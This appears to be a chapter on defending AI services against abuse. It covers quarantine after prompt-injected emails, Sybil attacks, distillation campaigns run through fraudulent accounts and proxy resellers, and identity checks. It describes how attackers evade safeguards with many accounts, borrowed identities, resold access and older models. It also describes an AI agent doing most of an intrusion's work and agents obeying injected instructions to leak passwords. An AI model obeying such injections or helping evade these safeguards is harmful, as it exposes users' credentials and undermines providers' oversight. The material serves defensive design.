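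Each task looked legitimate to Anthropic's systems on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) That pace shows that a program was doing the work, but many legitimate coding agents are just as fast. Anthropic also noticed that the agent was reading far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information. An agent summarising a company's old tickets might show the same imbalance, so Anthropic needed several signals together to justify a ban.

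The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It gave up some chance to observe the group by banning accounts before the investigation ended, but an account that makes one request a second can make 86,400 requests for each day it stays active. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such operations earlier.

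Brown and colleagues cite the case as evidence that providers can act against accounts even when individual requests look harmless. The case supports that claim, but several intrusions succeeded before the bans. Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts or the date the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how quickly it detected the group. It also didn't report how many honest customers had accounts that looked similar.

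### When an email makes an honest user look hostile

The false IT email can make Dana look like the attacker. A monitor that checks content may flag her session even if the agent ignores the email. If the agent follows its instructions, the log records an attempted theft under her name.

In the first case the operator should leave the session running and remove the email. In the second it should freeze the session, but Dana's account and her other sessions can stay open. In both cases the operator should isolate the email and any copies in other people's mailboxes. It should suspect Dana only if it has evidence from something she controls, such as her own messages.

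A long-term record should make the same distinction. If the software added text from emails and web pages to Dana's list of suspicious requests, people who receive a lot of hostile mail would gradually start to look like attackers. Finance and support staff would probably be affected most. The operator should record suspicious outside text against its sender or source, and include only what Dana wrote in her record.

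### When someone provokes a quarantine

An attacker may plant an instruction just to get a session frozen. Suppose a contractor wants to delay Dana's work before a deadline. If the gateway freezes any session that contains a planted instruction, he can stop her agent by emailing her one, even if the agent ignores it. A company could disrupt a competitor's public sales agent in the same way.

Judging actions removes the easiest version of this attack, since the agent has to attempt something forbidden before the gateway reacts. But some injections still work, and the operator can't ignore an agent that is trying to leak a password. The practical defence is to help the victim recover quickly from a freeze the attacker provokes. The gateway can block the forbidden call, freeze only that session, and let Dana open a new one that leaves out the contractor's email, so she loses a few minutes.

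The contractor could also try to overwhelm the reviewers. If he sent the email to all two thousand staff and their agents obeyed it 3% of the time, about the average success rate in the public contest described earlier, the gateway would freeze 60 sessions. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 30 hours. The software should group sessions that read the same email so that a reviewer can decide about the email once. After the first confirmed case, it should also withhold further mail from that sender, but only if the mail system has verified the address. Otherwise the contractor could forge the finance director's name and get her mail blocked.

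People can also report each other falsely, so a colleague's complaint is a good reason to review a session but a poor reason to freeze it automatically.

### One service account for a thousand staff

Suppose an older department system connects a thousand staff to the helpdesk agent through one service account, and each person starts one session a day. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag ten sessions on an average day. If any flag froze the whole account, false flags would lock everyone out almost every day. Even at a 0.1% rate, they would do so on 63% of days.

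A record of the 30 most suspicious requests is also much weaker evidence when it covers many people. One person who makes 30 unusual requests deserves a closer look, but a thousand people will make that many between them without anyone doing anything wrong.

The operator should isolate the session if the gateway can identify it, or the person if the department's system passes on a verified name. If neither is possible, the operator can switch off the dangerous tool for the whole account and leave the other tools on. Staff would lose automatic password resets for an hour but could still open tickets and search for answers. This is unfair to the other 999 people, but much less so than suspending the whole account.

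The operator should freeze the whole account when its credential has probably leaked. Evidence of a leak includes requests from an unfamiliar server, or helpdesk sessions that match no message in the department's own records. Every session under the account is then in doubt, and the operator should replace the credential before restoring access.

### What an affected user is owed

Someone who loses access should be told promptly through a channel they can still use. If the company has suspended an employee's whole account, an email to that account won't reach them. Anthropic lets people log in with a banned account to reach its appeal form, and individual subscribers banned for breaking its usage rules can still export their data. A company can similarly leave one page open to suspended staff, or give them a phone number to call.

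The notice should name the session and the action that caused the freeze, so that an honest user can explain it. It needn't reveal the detector's threshold or the exact words that triggered it, because those details would help an attacker more than they would help Dana. The reviewer should see the same record that the detector used, including the text the agent read, because Dana may never have opened the email that led to the action.

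Published figures are a poor guide to how often bans are wrong. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). It reversed about 4% of appealed bans, or 0.14% of all bans. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because some innocent people don't appeal. Many banned accounts may also be disposable, giving their owners no reason to appeal.

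Bans have since increased much faster than any review team could easily grow. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals include bans for violating its terms and regional restrictions as well as for harmful use. If people appealed at the 2024 rate, 11.4 million bans would lead to about 370,000 appeals in six months, or roughly 2,000 a day.

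A company helpdesk has far fewer cases, so it can use a better process. A reviewer could look at any frozen session within an hour and any suspended account the same day, and a different person could hear the appeal. If nobody reviews a frozen session in time, the operator could restore its harmless tools and keep only the account resets blocked. When a reviewer clears Dana, the operator should also delete the flag from her record so that the next false alarm doesn't look like a second offence.

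## One actor with many accounts, and identity checks as the reply

Anthropic reported 11.4 million account bans for the first half of 2026, and some of the people behind those accounts probably opened new ones. Authentication, rate limiting and quarantine all have this weakness because they act on accounts. A gateway checks an account's credential, counts its requests and freezes its sessions, but a person or organisation doing harm can hold thousands of accounts.

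Dana's company has some natural protection because it creates one account for each employee, and a stranger can't add a hundred employees to the payroll. The public payslip form has no such protection, because anyone can open a hundred email addresses. Most AI providers are in much the same position as the form. So was Moltbook, where about 17,000 people had registered 1.5 million agents.

### The Sybil attack

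Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, a term Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack* for forging multiple identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store one another's files. A user might keep copies on three computers in case one fails or cheats. If all three are one machine using three names, the extra copies give no protection.

Without an authority that everyone trusts, two newcomers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one machine couldn't do alone. Suppose each newcomer has a minute to solve a puzzle that the slowest honest computer, perhaps an old laptop, can only just solve in time. A machine with ρ times that computer's power can solve ρ puzzles in the minute, so an attacker with a thousand times the power can pass as a thousand newcomers.

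The system also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass each test and collect identities without limit. Recommendations from existing members don't help much. If any three members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who has three identities can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concludes that a large system needs an authority to certify identities, because the alternatives depend on unrealistic assumptions. Later researchers found few other solutions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, and about half either propose certification or describe the problem without solving it.

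An AI provider decides who gets an account, but it usually doesn't know who is asking for one. It relies on organisations that might know, such as phone companies, card issuers and governments. If a provider allows one account per phone number, for example, an attacker can open as many accounts as they can buy numbers for. Douceur warns that a system that relies on another organisation to establish identity can weaken when that organisation changes its practices.

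### The value of extra accounts

One account with a token bucket can send at most B + rT requests in T minutes. Someone with m accounts can send

m(B + rT)

If one account can send 620 requests in an hour, as in the earlier example, ten accounts can send 6,200. The operator could cut each account's limit to a tenth, but that would also restrict honest users, and the attacker could get back to 6,200 by opening ninety more accounts.

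Extra accounts also weaken quarantine. In the earlier example where the operator catches 5% of failed tries, the attacker succeeds before being caught 17% of the time. With k accounts that the operator can't connect to one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.17)^k

For ten accounts this is 84%. If the operator can tell that all ten belong to one person and freezes them together, the chance falls back to 17%. If it can sort them only into two groups of five, the chance is 31%. The chance therefore depends on how many separate groups the operator sees, not on the number of accounts. The calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one account that helps with the next, so the real figures could be higher.

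Detection also determines how much a successful attack costs. In the same example, the attacker needs about six accounts on average, which cost about $6 at $1 each or $180 at $30 each. If the operator catches half of all failed tries, the attacker needs about fifty accounts, which cost about $50 or $1,500 at the same prices. The effects of better detection and more expensive accounts multiply, so a provider with weak detection gains little from making accounts expensive.

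A cap on the whole system's activity doesn't grow with m. Dana's company could allow the helpdesk agent 100 account resets a day in total. But someone with enough accounts could use up all 100 and leave everyone else waiting, so a human review should start well before the agent reaches the cap.

### 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to distil its model Claude, which means training weaker models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission. It argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

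The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. Under the token bucket above, one account could send 670 requests in about 65 minutes, and 24,000 accounts together could send 14.9 million in an hour. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access from accounts elsewhere. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

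The requests were often harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might write. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and the servers involved to connect the accounts. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same people on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise, but details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public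 product plans.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

MEXC reports that none of the three companies responded to requests for comment. The figures and attributions therefore come only from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports US export controls against China. The shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that many accounts worked together, but identifying who controlled them depends more on data that only Anthropic holds.

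After the campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers for distillation requests and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also started work on making Claude's answers less useful for training a copy. This last measure doesn't depend on linking accounts, because it applies to every answer, whoever receives it.

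### Linking accounts without linking strangers

Every signal Anthropic used can also link unrelated people. Staff in one office share a network address, a company may pay for fifty accounts with one card, and students on the same course may send the same prompt on the same evening.

These coincidences matter because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million produces 5,000 false links. An attacker with 100 accounts adds only 4,950 true links. Even if the test finds all of these, about half of its links are false. Software that assigns every chain of linked accounts to a single owner would then join strangers into large groups, and one ban could remove a whole group.

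An operator should require several independent signals before it bans a group of accounts, such as a shared payment card, synchronised timing and near-identical requests. A single weak signal can still justify a milder step, such as a shared rate limit.

Failing to link related accounts is also a problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that account monitoring can't reveal whether the people behind separate accounts are pooling the answers they get.

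### Larger campaigns and quieter accounts

The campaigns continued after the February report. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers about a campaign by people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The table shows how few exchanges each account made on average. These averages are approximate because Anthropic rounded most of its counts.

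| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

A limit of thirty messages an hour, like the one on Dana's account, allows 720 a day. If each account had spread its requests evenly, that limit would have affected only Alibaba's busiest day. Six requests a day is fewer than many honest users send in a morning.

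Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a proxy network can serve several organisations at once. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all those accounts together, instead of banning them one at a time. This takes longer, and at Alibaba's peak each extra day would have let through nearly 3 million more exchanges.

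The person typing may not know that Claude is answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The forwarded requests contained customers' private data, including working passwords. Verifying the account holder in such a case would reveal nothing about the person who wrote the request.

The US government made similar accusations in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article notes that the published figures don't show how much the wider Chinese AI industry depends on distillation.

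### OpenAI's checks on who gets more

If linking accounts is unreliable, a provider can make each account harder to obtain. OpenAI has moved in this direction since April 2025, when it began asking organisations to verify themselves before using its more advanced models. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* says this check used government-issued identity documents.

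On 5 February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people it has vetted more freedom to use its models for security work. An honest researcher's request can look just like an attacker's, so OpenAI bases access partly on the user's identity.

In April, OpenAI added more tiers and a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

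A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI also changed how members log in. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from 1 June individual members who used the most capable and permissive models would have to turn on a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. A passkey uses a secret to answer a challenge from the real website but never sends the secret itself, so a fake login page can't collect it. The setting also shortens login sessions and turns off account recovery by email and text message. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing.

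OpenAI then stopped accepting passkeys stored only in software. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret has to stay on a device that nobody can copy. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, mentions markets for resold accounts among the pressures behind the change and gives 1 September as the deadline for individuals to start using a physical key. OpenAI's current rules give existing members until 1 October.

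OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. As of late November 2026, OpenAI offers these tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Access for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody needs to apply | Ordinary safeguards, no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

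GPT-6 Cyber requires Daybreak Red and a separate approval. Organisations using it through the API must also send requests from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key won't work from any other address.

Daybreak is off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to turn it on for particular staff or projects, and the person or program making a request has to select it. Someone who steals a key from one of the customer's other projects is still subject to the ordinary safeguards. Customers may not resell the access or use it in products for outsiders. Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

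### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. According to Axios, only about 40 organisations were getting access in April 2026. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody in cybersecurity should be "picking winners and losers."

A list of 40 organisations makes a Sybil attack very difficult, because Anthropic can check each one individually and an attacker can't quickly invent a plausible new one. The remaining risk is that someone takes over or misuses an account on the list. Suppose each user has an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their account. The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 4% with 40 users and 98% with 4,000. But 40 organisations may have thousands of staff, so a short list of organisations needs strong logins as much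 as a long list of individuals does.

Anthropic later gave the public a version with more safeguards, Fable 5. It released the model in early June and withdrew it a few days later because of US export controls, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. The government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 30 June, and Fable 5 returned. In September, Mythos 5 was still closed to the general public, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it or Mythos Preview. One would expect this if the companies that wanted to distil them couldn't get access.

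Zhipu had access to Fable and tried to use it to improve its own models' security skills, but Fable's safeguards led it to give up. It switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A provider that protects only its newest model should expect attackers to try the older ones.

Anthropic checks the identities of some users of its public models. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says these checks began in April 2026. A selected user has to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic requires this for certain capabilities and when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An identity check is gentler than an immediate ban on a suspected account, because an honest user with the right document can clear up a false alarm in a few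 minutes.

### Privacy and honest people who fail the check

Identity checks require people to trust the company that collects their documents. A leaked face scan is more serious than a leaked API key because people can't change their faces. A check can also link a person's legal name to everything they have asked a model, which may deter journalists and security researchers whose work is lawful.

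Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that its partners may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. An earlier version of the same page adds that Anthropic can look at the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images, and that Persona encrypts the data and must delete it within set limits. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has promised not to train its models on users' faces. These limits are sensible, but users can't confirm that either company keeps to them.

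Some honest people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic refuses digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a new passport may have nothing acceptable to show. Access also depends on where people live. WIRED found that users in China often reported being suspended without warning, and most of them presumably wanted to write code, not train a rival model. They were breaking Anthropic's regional rules, which apply equally to students and competing laboratories.

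OpenAI's programme excludes people in other ways. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical key, they can't apply for Daybreak Red, and in some regions they can't apply at all. An independent researcher may therefore be unable to use tools that a large company's junior staff can. OpenAI responds that everyone still has the standard models, individuals can apply for Blue, and it may open the programme in more regions.

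Strict security can also lock out legitimate users. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the protection. This is deliberate, since an impostor could otherwise talk staff into a reset, as one might with Dana's helpdesk. OpenAI says on the same page that it removed access from some individual Blue members after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't override a failed verification either. A provider that requires identity checks for access should let people appeal errors in those checks to a human, just as it should for mistaken bans.

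### Borrowed identities

A document check shows that a real person took part, but not who will use the account afterwards. Qian describes a supply chain in which some people register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign phone numbers, and others handle payment. To get past a selfie check, middlemen can use AI-generated documents and faces, or travel to poorer countries and recruit people to complete it in person. In the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove that they are human, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30.

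At $30 per identity, checks would be better at stopping casual abusers than well-funded organisations. Creating 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges in the February report. A company building a leading AI model could easily afford that. Someone who wants ten accounts to harass a helpdesk would have to pay $300, and might not bother.

The people whose faces are used may suffer much greater harm. Qian points out that a buyer can reuse the same face to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the person who sold it may be held legally responsible. A provider that adds a face check increases the demand for faces.

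Physical keys help against stolen accounts because they make it much harder to take over a person's login remotely. They don't protect an API key that a program sends automatically, and the proxy services that Anthropic investigated often used API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The list of approved network addresses is therefore useful as well. Neither measure stops a member who wants to share access, since they can lend someone the physical key or type in requests on their behalf.

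OpenAI keeps some safeguards on members after approving them, and anyone who loses access because their security setup no longer meets the rules has to verify their identity again. This gives OpenAI some chance to catch someone using a borrowed identity from their behavior.

### Resellers who hide the user

Proxy services, known in China as transfer stations, let many people use one account. The provider sees the proxy's address and the account holder's name, but not the customer's address or name. If the $30 identity serves a hundred customers, it costs 30 cents per customer. Qian found Claude on sale through such services for as little as 10% of the official price.

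Resellers make this possible by collecting free sign-up credits and dividing one $200 subscription among many users. They may also buy accounts opened with stolen cards, and some secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Developers in China say some operators make their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, although Qian couldn't confirm how common this is. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such records, and that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company.

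Per-user controls don't work behind a dishonest reseller, who can invent customer identifiers or give every request a new one. The provider can still limit or freeze the reseller's account, but according to Qian a new proxy can be running within hours.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses evolving detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt proxy networks. Uren expects the resellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because the trade is profitable. The growth from 16 million exchanges in February's report to Alibaba's 151 million is consistent with that, although Anthropic may have become better at detection.

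Uren sees more promise in direct action against particular companies. Anthropic has suggested penalties, and noted that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. A fine applies to the organisation however many accounts it holds. But Uren doubts that the US government will risk its relations with China to impose such penalties. In June, the government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

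### Models that need no account

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider can check an identity, count requests or freeze a session. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it predicted that many models with strong security capabilities, some with open weights, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its best tools to defenders first.

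An identity check on a leading model is useful as long as that model can do something that downloadable ones can't. In the WIRED report, Qian puts Chinese models, which include some of the best open ones, six to nine months behind the leading US models. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can look for them with equally capable tools. Distillation may shorten that period, which gives providers another reason to look for accounts that work together.

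The helpdesk agent is different because a stranger who downloads a model as capable as the one Dana uses doesn't gain the authority to reset her payroll account. Her company can also identify its users far more easily than a public provider can, since it already knows its staff. It should give each person one account, close accounts when people leave, and match each request on the payslip form to a former employee's record instead of an email address. Someone with a hundred email addresses would then have only one person's allowance.
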